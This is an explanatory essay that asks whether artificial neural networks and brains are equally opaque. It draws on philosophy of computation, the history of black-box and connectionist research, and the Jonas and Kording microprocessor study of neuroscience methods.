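# Are artificial neural networks and brains equally opaque? What neuroscience, computer science and philosophy accept

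## What it means to call a network or a brain opaque

An artificial neural network (artificial network for short) is a computer system built from simple units joined by numerical weights. An automatic procedure called training sets the weights, and a trained network can sort images, translate a letter or hold a conversation. Engineers and journalists often call such systems black boxes because anyone can see what goes in and what comes out, but nobody can say quite what happens in between. Neuroscientists use the same phrase for the brain. This shared description suggests the equal-opacity claim, which is that artificial networks and brains (or the decisions people make) are opaque to the same degree.

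Researchers disagree about how opaque artificial neural networks are. The article *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box?* quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call such talk about engineered systems "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst". In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) grants that a language model's complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps behind an output, but holds that people know its operating principle, which is to predict the next piece of text.

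Whether networks and brains are equally opaque matters in neuroscience, in other sciences that use networks, and in law. Neuroscientists use artificial networks as models of the brain, and machine learning researchers now borrow methods from neuroscience, as The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes. If a network is as opaque as the brain, modelling the brain with one may only replace one system we don't understand with another. Opacity is a more immediate problem for scientists who rely on networks. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who considered letting networks choose which particle collisions to keep. The sorting procedure discards all but 100 of the 600 million events that the detectors register each second, and some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because nobody could reconstruct why the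 network had thrown an event away. Creel also reads the European Union's data protection regulation, in force since May 2018, as giving citizens a right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. How much explanation to demand depends partly on how much a human official could give.

### Artificial networks and brains

A unit in an artificial network receives numbers from other units or from outside the network. It multiplies each number by the weight on that connection, adds up the products and turns the sum into one new number, its activation. In the simplest design, the unit fires (activation 1) if the sum exceeds a threshold and stays silent (activation 0) if not. Most networks today have units with graded activations, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output.

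Training depends on that property. It starts from arbitrary weights, feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. People choose the arrangement of the units, the examples and the measure of error, but they do not choose what any particular unit comes to respond to, and usually they do not know.

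A brain consists of neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses to one another. Where two neurons meet, at a synapse, a pulse in one typically releases chemicals that make the other more or less likely to fire, and experience changes the strength of this effect. Weights loosely imitate synapses. Opinions differ on how loosely, and the historian of science Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". Researchers record the pulses of individual neurons with fine electrodes and use brain scanners to track blood flow through regions that contain large numbers of neurons. They also make connectomes, which map the connections between neurons in a nervous system but do not by themselves show what any neuron is doing at a given moment.

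### A network small enough to read

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either on (1) or off (0). Its job is to fire when exactly one of them is on. It has two hidden units, so called because they sit between the inputs and the output:

- h1 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 0.5;
- h2 fires if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.5;
- the output fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5.

With two inputs there are only four cases.

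| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The whole system consists of six weights (four weights of 1 between the inputs and hidden units, then 1 and −1 into the output) and three thresholds. A person can work out the rule from these numbers. Unit h1 detects when at least one input is on, unit h2 detects when both are on, and the output fires when at least one input is on, but not both.

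A different network does the same job. Let h1 fire if x1 − x2 exceeds 0.5, let h2 fire if x2 − x1 exceeds 0.5, and let the output fire if h1 + h2 exceeds 0.5. Then h1 fires when only the first input is on, and h2 fires when only the second is on. The outputs match the table in all four cases, so no one could tell the two networks apart from their inputs and outputs alone. Silencing a single unit would distinguish them. With h2 silenced, the original network gives the wrong output when both inputs are on, whereas the alternative does so when only the second is on. Deliberately silencing a unit is called an ablation, or a lesion in a brain.

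The example also shows why knowing what one unit does is not enough, since only the group of units can do the job. Suppose a single unit, with weights a and b and threshold t, had to do it alone. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so t cannot be below 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

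Guest and colleagues ask why researchers who understand a single unit should not also understand many hundreds or thousands. In a blog post replying to them, kripken (2026) answers that groups of units can do things no single unit can, because large enough networks can approximate any function from inputs to outputs and, when run in a loop, can in principle carry out any algorithm. Knowing the arithmetic of the units therefore reveals almost nothing about which algorithm a given network uses.

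When the nine numbers become billions, the weights are still visible and each unit still does simple arithmetic. But a person who read one weight a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to read a billion of them, and would then have a long list of numbers rather than a rule. Checking every possible input is also impossible, since even a picture of 20 by 20 black or white dots can take 2^400 forms, which is more than a 1 followed by 120 zeros. There may be no short rule that describes what the network does, and if there is one, someone has to discover it.

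### What people mean by "opaque"

A thing is opaque if people do not understand some stated aspect of it. People who argue about networks and brains conflate at least three such aspects.

A network or a brain can be opaque because investigators **cannot observe its parts**. This is a large part of what makes brains hard to understand. Chris Olah, who studies the insides of artificial networks, writes in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that he is sometimes struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's, since he can get the response of every unit to as many stimuli as he likes. Neural recordings are also noisy. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), estimating a neuron's underlying firing rate from a single trial generally takes powerful statistical methods to remove the noise, a problem that artificial networks do not pose. A network is transparent in this respect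 to anyone who holds its weights, but not to outsiders when a company keeps the weights secret.

A network or a brain can also be called opaque because nobody **can describe its workings briefly**. A full list of weights describes a network completely but doesn't help anyone understand it. People want a short description, such as "at least one, but not both". Observation alone doesn't provide one for either brains or networks. Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022) points out that new techniques let neuroscientists watch more and more neurons in action, but what those neurons compute is still an open question. Brains might even be less opaque than artificial networks in this sense. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites work on superposition as a sign that representations in artificial networks are more tangled than those in the brain. Superposition is the hypothesis that a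 network stores more concepts than it has units by having unrelated concepts share units.

A network or brain is opaque in the third respect when nobody **can know the reasons** for a particular decision, such as why a patient got a certain diagnosis or an applicant was refused a loan. A system can be opaque in this respect but not the other two, or the reverse. A bank clerk can explain a refusal without knowing anything about her own neurons, although psychologists have found that people sometimes confabulate, that is, sincerely give explanations that do not name the real cause. An engineer may know exactly which algorithm a program follows and still be unable to explain one odd result. In Creel's example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by balloon and corrupt the data, which studying the algorithm would not reveal.

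The little network above is transparent in all three respects. A large trained network with open weights is transparent in the first and mostly opaque in the second, so someone who says "we can see everything" and someone who says "we have no idea how it works" can both be right about the same machine.

kripken sorts the matter with a scheme from David Marr, a neuroscientist who distinguished three levels at which one can analyse a system: what it is for, which algorithm and representations it uses, and how the physical parts carry this out. With an artificial network, researchers know the purpose, because they set it, and the arithmetic, because they built it. They mostly do not know the algorithm in between. It has practical consequences. A chess program that calculates only three moves ahead will miss a threat that takes four, and an opponent who knows this can beat it, whereas an opponent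 who knows only that it plays chess and runs on a processor has nothing to go on. For a brain even the lowest level is incomplete, and the purpose of a given region is itself a matter for research.

### How philosophers have defined it

The most influential definition comes from work on computer simulations, such as climate models. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque to the person if a being of that kind could not know them all. Humphreys thought most simulations were essentially opaque to humans because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to follow.

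On this definition, opacity is a relation between a process and someone trying to know it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, finds that writers on AI shift between this definition and treating opacity as a property of the system itself. The relational definition is easy to extend to brains. Crooked Timber (2026), a blog by academics, does this by arguing that many processes in a person's own brain are inaccessible to that person, who can still track their inputs and outputs.

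The definition counts a system as opaque unless someone knows *all* the relevant elements. Nobody knows all of them for a brain, or for a large network if they include the role of every unit. Both therefore count as opaque, but the definition gives no way to compare how opaque they are. Humphreys noted that one could also define partial opacity, but left that to the reader.

*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) raises a further difficulty, which is how to decide what counts as a relevant element. A simulation can be described coarsely as one computation or finely as billions of additions. On the coarse description, a scientist may well know all the elements, in which case the simulation is not opaque. On the fine one, it is doubtful that each addition matters to anybody. The same problem arises for brains, where the elements might be regions, neurons, synapses or molecules. Beisbart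 proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. He has simulations in mind, but a comparison of networks with brains also needs a notion of opacity that allows for degrees.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine 'thinks'* distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and states keep some algorithms secret, and most people lack the training to read code. The third source is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason and attach meanings to things, which would leave some systems opaque even to an expert with full access. The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* treats this mismatch as a variant of the opacity Humphreys described. Disclosure removes secrecy and education teaches people to read code,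 but neither does much about the mismatch, which is why people compare networks with brains.

Creel puts secrecy and lack of training aside and asks what a skilled person may still fail to know about a computer system. She distinguishes:

- **functional transparency**, knowing which algorithm the system follows as a whole;
- **structural transparency**, knowing how the code carries that algorithm out;
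- **run transparency**, knowing what happened on one particular run, with its actual hardware and data.

Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. On this point she disagrees with Humphreys, who suggested that an opaque computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel answers that speed is not the obstacle. A programmer can understand a trivial calculation perfectly well even though a modern computer runs it too fast to watch. A very long program would take more than a lifetime to check at any speed, and a person who did check every step might still not see how the steps together produce the result.

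Creel's main example is an artificial network. Someone with the weights and an input image could trace the response of each of thousands of units and so predict how the network will classify the image. The network still lacks functional transparency, because that person would not know why it succeeded, how much each unit contributed, or why another network classifies differently. Creel adds in a footnote that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the network ends up with. Researchers wrote the first and know it well. This distinction partly explains the disagreement between Vannacci and Amodei, since we can know that a model came about by learning to predict text without knowing what it came to do inside.

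Creel's scheme fits brains less well, because nobody wrote a brain's code and a brain has no program text separate from the tissue that runs it. But her central point, that a complete record of the steps need not yield the algorithm, also applies to brains. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of data, and someone could search it for a long time without recognising turbulence or temperature.

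### Interpretability in AI and in neuroscience

Researchers who try to reduce opacity usually speak of making a network interpretable, a term that also causes confusion. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, argue that it means different things in AI and neuroscience. In AI, interpreting a network means finding out how its components contribute to its output. In neuroscience, where the network serves as a model of the brain, it means matching those components with things neuroscientists recognise, such as particular brain areas or the feedback from higher areas to lower ones.

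Some techniques serve both purposes. A researcher can generate the image that most excites a given unit, or measure how much a given feature contributes to the network's answer. But success in one field does not bring success in the other. Unit h2 in the small network is fully understood, since we know it detects when both inputs are on. Yet it is uninterpretable to a neuroscientist who wants to know which cells in the visual system it stands for, because it stands for none. Kar and colleagues add that the right match depends on what the model is for. A model meant to predict the signal from a brain scanner, which pools the activity of many cells, does not need units that correspond to single neurons.

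They conclude that the two fields can pursue their aims in parallel and independently. They also remark in passing that researchers have full access to a network's internal components, "unlike the brain", yet they still call networks black boxes. A neuroscientist who calls a network uninterpretable may therefore mean only that it maps poorly onto the brain, which does not support the claim that networks and brains are equally opaque.

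### Weak, strong and in-principle versions

The claim that artificial neural networks and brains are equally opaque comes in three strengths. The **weak version** is that neither system is well understood. The **strong version** is that people understand both equally little today. The **in-principle version** is that both are equally hard to understand, no matter what tools people use.

The weak, strong and in-principle versions of the claim need different evidence. The weak version requires only large gaps in what researchers know about each system, so it can be true even if they know ten times as much about one as about the other. The strong version requires a way to measure understanding of both on a common scale, and it could be true this year and false the next as either field advances. The in-principle version concerns limits on how well the systems can be understood, so present ignorance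 cannot establish it. It needs an argument that the two would be equally hard to understand even with better recordings, mathematics and computers. The strong version does not follow from the in-principle version, because researchers could have made more progress on one of two equally difficult systems.

Anyone who defends a version of the claim also needs to state in what respect networks and brains are opaque. If "opaque" means that investigators cannot observe the parts, the strong version is false for any network whose weights they have. The claim is more interesting if "opaque" means that investigators cannot briefly describe how the system works, or cannot give the reasons for its decisions.

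A neuroscientist who says that nobody really understands either a brain or a large network is asserting the weak version of the claim. An engineer who replies that networks will be understood long before brains, because we can read every weight and rerun the network with one of them changed, is denying the in-principle version. Both can be right. They would disagree if the neuroscientist added that we understand the two *equally* little today. Access to the weights would not refute that, because having access to every part is not yet understanding what the parts do together. Listing unsolved problems on both sides would not prove it either. The two would first have to agree on what counts as understanding more, and Beisbart's definition, which refers to degrees of difficulty, gives no unit for measuring them.

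## How brains and artificial networks came to be called black boxes together

The idea that people might build a machine without knowing how it works is older than modern artificial networks. Turing (1950), the mathematician and computing pioneer, raised it in an essay on whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation. He guessed that the machine would need to store no more than about a billion binary digits. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at his pace would have needed fifty years to write that much, even if they discarded nothing. Turing preferred to write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments.

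Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that learning changes a machine's rules, which are supposed to be fixed. He answered that the basic operating rules stay the same and learning alters only less fundamental ones. This is close to Creel's distinction between the algorithm that guides training and the one that a network ends up with.

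Turing was describing the ignorance of a teacher, who does not normally look inside the pupil. He did not claim that a learning machine would be as hard to understand as a brain. He thought that an experimenter who could trace the cause of a weakness in the machine could probably also think of a change that would fix it.

### The black box as a method

The phrase "black box" came to the study of brains from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, explained it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), a textbook on how machines and organisms regulate themselves. An engineer is given a sealed box and must work out what he can about its contents by applying voltages to its input terminals and watching its output terminals. Ashby mentions a faulty secret bomb-sight, which someone had to judge worth sending for repair or not without opening it. He thought that a clinician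 who tests the speech of a patient with brain damage faces the same problem, as does a psychologist who watches a rat in a maze and tries to deduce something about neurons he cannot observe.

Ashby's method was to record a box's inputs and outputs and look for regularities. In one example, the box has an input with two settings, α and β, and an output that can be f, g, h or j. From a record of 17 moments, the experimenter can work out which output follows which.

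| Input setting | After f | After g | After h | After j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

The experimenter can now predict the box's next output in seven of the eight possible situations, but does not know whether it contains gears or wires. Ashby concluded that everything anyone can learn about a black box comes from rearranging such a record. An experimenter using this method could not tell apart the two small networks described earlier, which give the same outputs by different means.

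Ashby's box is opaque because the investigator cannot observe its parts. A living brain was largely a black box in this sense in 1956, but an artificial network whose weights can be inspected is not. Ashby also used the term much more widely, writing that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes", even a bicycle, since a rider sees the pedals and chain but not the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. If a bicycle is a black box, we cannot infer from the shared label whether a brain and a network are equally hard to understand.

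### Hidden units that looked like neurons

The comparison became more specific in the 1980s, when psychologists and neuroscientists took up connectionism, the attempt to explain mental abilities with artificial networks. Researchers could train a small network on a task that brains also perform, then compare its hidden units with recordings from real neurons.

David Zipser and Richard Andersen did this in 1988 for a problem in vision. Working out where an object lies requires knowing both where its image falls on the retina and where the eyes are pointing. If the eyes point 20 degrees to the right and the image falls 5 degrees left of centre, the object is 15 degrees to the right. Neurons in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, respond to both kinds of information in complicated ways. According to Zipser, the network learned the task easily, and its hidden units developed responses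 much like those of the parietal neurons. The hidden units accounted in considerable detail for about half the neurons in the area. This surprised researchers, who had assumed that only a network closely modelled on real cortex could produce such responses.

Zipser took the result as a hopeful sign that trained networks could help reveal how the brain represents things internally. He was not claiming that either system is opaque. But if hidden units resemble neurons, anyone who finds the hidden units baffling has reason to worry that the neurons will be baffling too.

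David Robinson, who studied eye movements at Johns Hopkins University, drew that more pessimistic conclusion. He had chosen an unusually simple part of the nervous system. Eye muscles never pull against each other and always move the same load, so a single equation connects the firing of the neurons that drive them to the position and velocity of the eye. The core of the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns is only three neurons long. In *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, Robinson describes what happens where three commands meet in the brainstem: one to follow a moving target, one to compensate for a head movement and one to jump to a new target. A block diagram of the system, in which each box stands for a function, would show three arrows coming together. An electrode in this region instead finds neurons whose firing rate R is a mixture:

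R = R₀ + aP + bV + cS

Here P, V and S are the eye velocities that the three commands specify, and R₀ is the neuron's background rate. The coefficients a, b and c differ from one neuron to the next, seemingly at random. Suppose a neuron has a background rate of 100 pulses a second and coefficients of 2, 1 and 0.5. If it fires at 120 pulses a second, the eyes might be following a target at 10 degrees a second, compensating for a head movement at 20, or jumping at 40. An observer couldn't tell which from this neuron alone. The neurons that drive the eye muscles still receive the right total, because the mixtures add up correctly across the population.

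Robinson and Thomas Anastasio trained an artificial network on the same problem in 1989, and after training its hidden units followed the same kind of equation. A year later they trained another network to compensate for head movements that combined nodding and tilting. Physiologists often ask which coordinate system a neuron works in, such as that of the ear's balance organs or that of the eye muscles. The hidden units in this network fitted neither. The directions of rotation they were most sensitive to varied widely, and recordings from cats showed the same for real neurons. Robinson wondered whether the question about coordinate systems had any meaning.

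Robinson set out his general conclusion in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992). Engineers use networks for problems that are too complex for conventional methods, and they don't examine the hidden units one at a time, because most would make no sense. Physiologists spend their careers examining brain cells one at a time. Robinson thought that hidden units carried only "bits and scraps of signals", and that they would be harder to interpret in more complex tasks. He judged it futile to explain any real neural network cell by cell, and suggested that researchers may have to settle for understanding the brain at higher levels of organisation.

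Of the claims from the connectionist years described here, Robinson's claim comes closest to the in-principle version, since better electrodes alone would not turn fragments into explanations. But it concerns only explaining a system by asking what each unit means. It does not show that networks or brains cannot be understood in other ways, and Robinson's own work suggests that they can. He understood how the mixed signals in his small networks produced the right eye movements, and he admitted that this was possible because the eye-movement system is so simple. He feared that more complicated systems would defeat such analysis, but he had not demonstrated it.

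Ashby had already suggested asking simpler questions about systems with too many parts to follow. Astronomers studying a cluster of 20,000 stars, for example, may want to know whether it will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. They do not really want the path of every star, which would fill many volumes with numbers.

Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, offered an answer of this kind for one of Robinson's examples. After the eyes move to a new position, a group of neurons must fire steadily to hold them there. Robinson had trained a network to do this and found that its units looked remarkably like the neurons he recorded, but he thought the technology to test how the real cells do it did not exist. He called this a "true roadblock". Seung proposed that the group has a continuous line of stable activity patterns, one for each eye position. A command shifts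 the activity along the line to a new pattern, which then persists. This requires the neurons to excite one another by just the right amount. If their activity would otherwise fade by a tenth in some short period, the feedback must restore exactly that tenth, or the eyes will drift. Seung supported the idea by reinterpreting existing data, so it remained a hypothesis. Still, it describes briefly what the group does without giving each neuron a separate meaning.

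### An early dissent

Eberhard Fetz, who recorded neurons in moving monkeys at the University of Washington, published an article on the subject in the same journal issue as Robinson. He agreed that neurons often don't fit the neat concepts that physiologists impose on them. But in *Saving the baby*, his reply to critics, he sharply distinguished neurons from hidden units. He wrote that with an animal's neurons "one is only guessing about their function", whereas in a network model one can show what a hidden unit does by tracing its connections.

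Fetz used this difference to make sense of "rogue" cells, neurons that seem to fire in ways unsuited to the current movement. Others held that these cells do no harm because cells that fire suitably outnumber them. Fetz's simulations suggested that the unsuitable parts of the rogue cells' signals might cancel out, leaving a useful contribution. Detecting this requires knowing where each signal goes, as researchers do in a simulation.

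Fetz therefore rejected the equal-opacity claim, at least for small networks, about thirty years before the present debate about language models. He also thought that findings from a network could apply to an animal if the network's units and the animal's neurons behaved alike. His critics John Kalaska and Donald Crammond warned that researchers may notice the units that resemble neurons and overlook the rest. Fetz replied that researchers should check whether the matching units and neurons are typical of their groups. This test is also fair to apply to Zipser and Andersen's network, whose hidden units did not account for about half of the parietal neurons.

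### Is a trained network a theory?

Psychologists wanted theories of abilities such as reading, and some doubted that a network trained to read would be such a theory. Michael McCloskey's *Networks and Theories* (1991) argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, although they may help people develop theories.

The two small networks described earlier show why someone might think so, since they do the same task and training might produce either. Suppose a psychologist trains a network, gets one of the two, and claims that it explains how people perform the task. Until she examines the units, she cannot say whether the explanation is "at least one, but not both" or "only the first, or only the second". If she can say which, that statement is her theory, and the network is where she got the idea. With a network of thousands of units, she might get the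 right behaviour without being able to say how the network produces it.

Mark Seidenberg, who built networks of this kind, replied in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) that some researchers use a network to implement a theory they already hold, while others treat connectionism as a small set of general principles that apply to many abilities. In the second case, the principles can contribute to a theory. Goldsmith (1998) reports that Seidenberg also borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive theories, which describe phenomena systematically, and explanatory ones. On this view, critics who complained that networks were not theories were looking for merely descriptive theories.

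Neither side's argument depended on networks being as opaque as brains. McCloskey's conclusion would hold even if networks were far easier to study than brains, because we can build a machine that has an ability without understanding that ability. A similar worry led to the later complaint that network models replace one black box with another.

### Full knowledge without understanding

Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of units, greatly improved the performance of artificial neural networks in the 2010s and brought them back into neuroscience. In *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2018) reports growing unease among the scientists who used them.

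One of her examples is the decoder, a program that translates signals from the brain's motor cortex into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades, decoders relied on an assumption from 1986, that each neuron fires most for movements in one preferred direction and gradually less for directions further from it. Researchers now think the assumption is wrong, but anyone could understand it. A Stanford group led by Krishna Shenoy later trained an artificial network to translate signals into movements without assuming anything about what the neurons represent. It did better than the established decoders, but its builders had little insight into how.

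Chirimuuta also discusses a 2015 article by the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli. They observed that researchers know every connection in an artificial network, how each unit behaves, the rule used to train the network and all its training data, yet do not understand in any meaningful way how it works or agree on what would count as understanding. They suggested a test from physics, that people understand a theory if they can say something about the solutions to its equations without solving them. Someone who has to run a network to find out what it will do fails that test. Gao and Ganguli applied the same standard to brains. A simulation of a brain circuit down to the channels in each cell's membrane might predict behaviour perfectly, but they would not say they understood the circuit if running the simulation were the only way to predict anything.

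This supports only the weak version, as does Creel's point that a complete record of the steps need not reveal the algorithm. Chirimuuta herself thinks artificial networks are not literally black boxes, since their makers know so much about the inside. She adds that researchers have analysed very small networks, and she allows that a mathematical breakthrough might one day let them analyse large ones, which would be impossible if the in-principle version were true.

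Other neuroscientists admitted that they did not understand artificial networks but explicitly denied that networks and brains are opaque in the same way. In *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) warn that a researcher may train a network that predicts brain activity well and still not understand how it computes anything. But they add that networks, "unlike brains", give perfect access to the whole system. A researcher can stop a network, retrain it under different conditions, or remove some of its parts and put them back. Storrs and Kriegeskorte therefore treat the lack of understanding as a reason to start studying the network.

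### From mechanisms to reasons

All these scientists were asking how a system works. The comparison with brains can also be used to argue about whether we should rely on a system. Defenders of opaque AI can point out that people cannot explain themselves either. We rely on doctors and judges without knowing what goes on in their brains, so it seems unfair to reject a machine because nobody knows what goes on inside it.

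But a radiologist, like the bank clerk mentioned earlier, can give a reason without describing a mechanism. She might say that a shadow on a scan worries her because its edge is ragged, and a colleague can look at the edge and disagree. A hospital that wants the same from an AI system is asking which features of the scan led to its output. Pointing out that the radiologist knows nothing about her own neurons does not answer that request. The defence must also claim that the ragged edge may not be what worried her, and that people's stated reasons are in general no more reliable than whatever explanation a machine can offer. That is a claim about human psychology, and recordings of hidden units or parietal neurons are not direct evidence for or against it.

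The two questions were already distinct in the literature by 2018. Chirimuuta notes that most discussions of interpretability concern whether ordinary users can see the reasons behind a system's decision. She asks instead what experts can know about the processing between input and output. The answers can differ, because people might be as poor as machines at giving their real reasons even if a network is much easier than a brain to take apart and study.

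## What happens when neuroscience's tools are tried on a fully known machine

Storrs and Kriegeskorte saw perfect access to artificial networks as a reason to start studying them. One argument for equal opacity holds that such access is worth much less than it seems. Neuroscientists study brains by recording cells, silencing parts and summarising the results statistically. If the same methods fail on a machine that holds no secrets, missing data cannot explain the failure, and complete access to an artificial network may not help either. Brains and networks would then be hard to understand for the same reason. The argument needs four things to be true:

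- the methods fail on a machine that researchers can observe and alter completely;
- the machine is similar enough to brains and artificial networks for the failure to carry over;
- the methods also fail on artificial networks themselves;
- complete access does not allow any better methods.

### Neuroscience's tools on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried neuroscience's methods on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They took the idea from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who had asked in 2002 whether a biologist could fix a radio. Another team had already photographed the chip's silicon through a microscope and traced every connection between its 3,510 transistors. With this wiring map, or connectome, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip accurately enough to run old video games, and they could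 record the state of every transistor at every moment.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so they simulated ten seconds of each.

Electrical engineering students learn that such a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (for example, by adding the numbers in two small stores called registers), and then fetches the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would produce this kind of explanation.

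The researchers first used an algorithm to sort the transistors in one region into types by their wiring, much as neuroscientists try to sort the cells in a connectome. Some types made sense, such as one whose transistors hold a stored value. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the list of types did not show how the processor computes anything.

Jonas and Kording next tried lesions, disabling each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one (the published counts add up to one more than the chip's total). The transistors help with simple operations such as addition, and one game may need a particular operation while starting up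 when another does not. A neuroscientist who saw damage abolish one behaviour and spare two others might nevertheless conclude that the damaged part is specialised for that behaviour, and so that some of the chip's transistors are specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, a graph of how its firing rate changes with some feature of the world. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a pulse and plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the article is directly involved in setting it. The brightness and the transistors' activity probably both changed as the game went from one stage to another.

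Averaging the activity of whole regions produced rhythms that looked a lot like brain waves, though the chip's particular frequencies are by-products of its computation. The researchers also tested which regions influence which using Granger causality, where A counts as influencing B if A's past activity helps predict what B will do next. This method correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, another store on the chip. But for *Pitfall* it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and for *Donkey Kong* it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

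Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimension reduction, which approximates thousands of activity records as sums of a few patterns. They reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method found real and important signals, but knowing that a chip has a clock explains very little about what the chip does between ticks.

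Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data would not be enough for neuroscientists to understand the brain with these methods. They think neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor with a different approach, and they do not conclude that the brain cannot be understood. They suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) also attributes the result to a lack of prior theory about which structures do which jobs. Press coverage in Communications of the ACM went further and concluded that we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics.

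### Whether the chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording urge caution about generalising from the chip to brains, because brains evolved, work more slowly and do far more in parallel. A neuron also typically has orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. But they point out that other differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because its transistors are all of one type, it has no random noise, and researchers can alter any part of the simulation. They see little reason to expect the same methods to produce more meaningful results on brains.

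Gaël Varoquaux, a machine-learning specialist in France, says that the 6502 chip is about as different from a brain as it could be, according to press coverage quoted in a reader's comment on Slashdot. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist's blog essay, explains why the difference might matter. Engineers deliberately keep the levels of a computer separate, so that people who write games need not think about transistors and the same program can run on different chips. As a result, there is no particular reason for a transistor's activity to correspond to anything on the screen. Brains and trained networks have no such separation, because both develop gradually, through small adjustments that improve what the whole system does. The essay suggests that this ties their parts more closely to things in the world.

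The essay's evidence is that the same tools have produced much more in brains and networks than in the chip. Neuroscientists have found "Jennifer Aniston neurons", cells that respond to one celebrity, and can selectively erase memories in animals. Researchers who study language models have found many units with recognisable meanings, and can steer a model's output by changing their activity. If the essay is right, the failure on the chip does not fully apply to brains or networks. But its author offers the explanation as a guess and asks whether anyone has argued it more rigorously.

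The same essay comes close to the equal-opacity claim in its last lines. Its author writes that neuroscientists can understand both brains and language models if understanding means finding internal variables that track the world, or sometimes changing behaviour by altering them. They can understand neither if it means having an account as clear as our account of how a key starts an engine. The author thinks the answer should probably be the same for both systems, whatever we mean by understanding. But this supports only the weak version of the claim, because the essay does not try to measure how far we are from completely explaining either system.

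### Testing the tools on artificial networks

We can avoid arguing by analogy with a chip by trying the tools on artificial networks themselves. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed doing this systematically. She argues that the test is fair if the network meets the tool's assumptions, even if it doesn't work like a brain. Most networks have no random noise or brain waves, for example, so they are poorly suited to testing tools that analyze either.

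Lindsay's proposal differs from the chip experiment in that nobody knows beforehand which algorithm a trained network uses. She writes that we are in "the same state of ignorance" toward a trained network as toward the brain, and counts this as an advantage. Researchers who already know the answer may steer a method toward it without noticing. Instead of checking a tool against a known answer, Lindsay wants what she calls experimentally-validated understanding, which requires the tool to suggest how the network works and a further experiment to confirm the suggestion.

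Lindsay's example is a network that recognises handwritten digits in noisy images. If a dimension-reduction method separates the network's activity into patterns that follow the digit and patterns that follow the noise, a researcher can remove the noise patterns and run the network again. If the analysis is right, the network should recognise more digits correctly. Lindsay grades the possible outcomes. The lowest grade is for results that nobody can interpret. The next is for results that offer some intuition, followed by results clear enough to suggest an experiment. The highest is for results that the experiment confirms.

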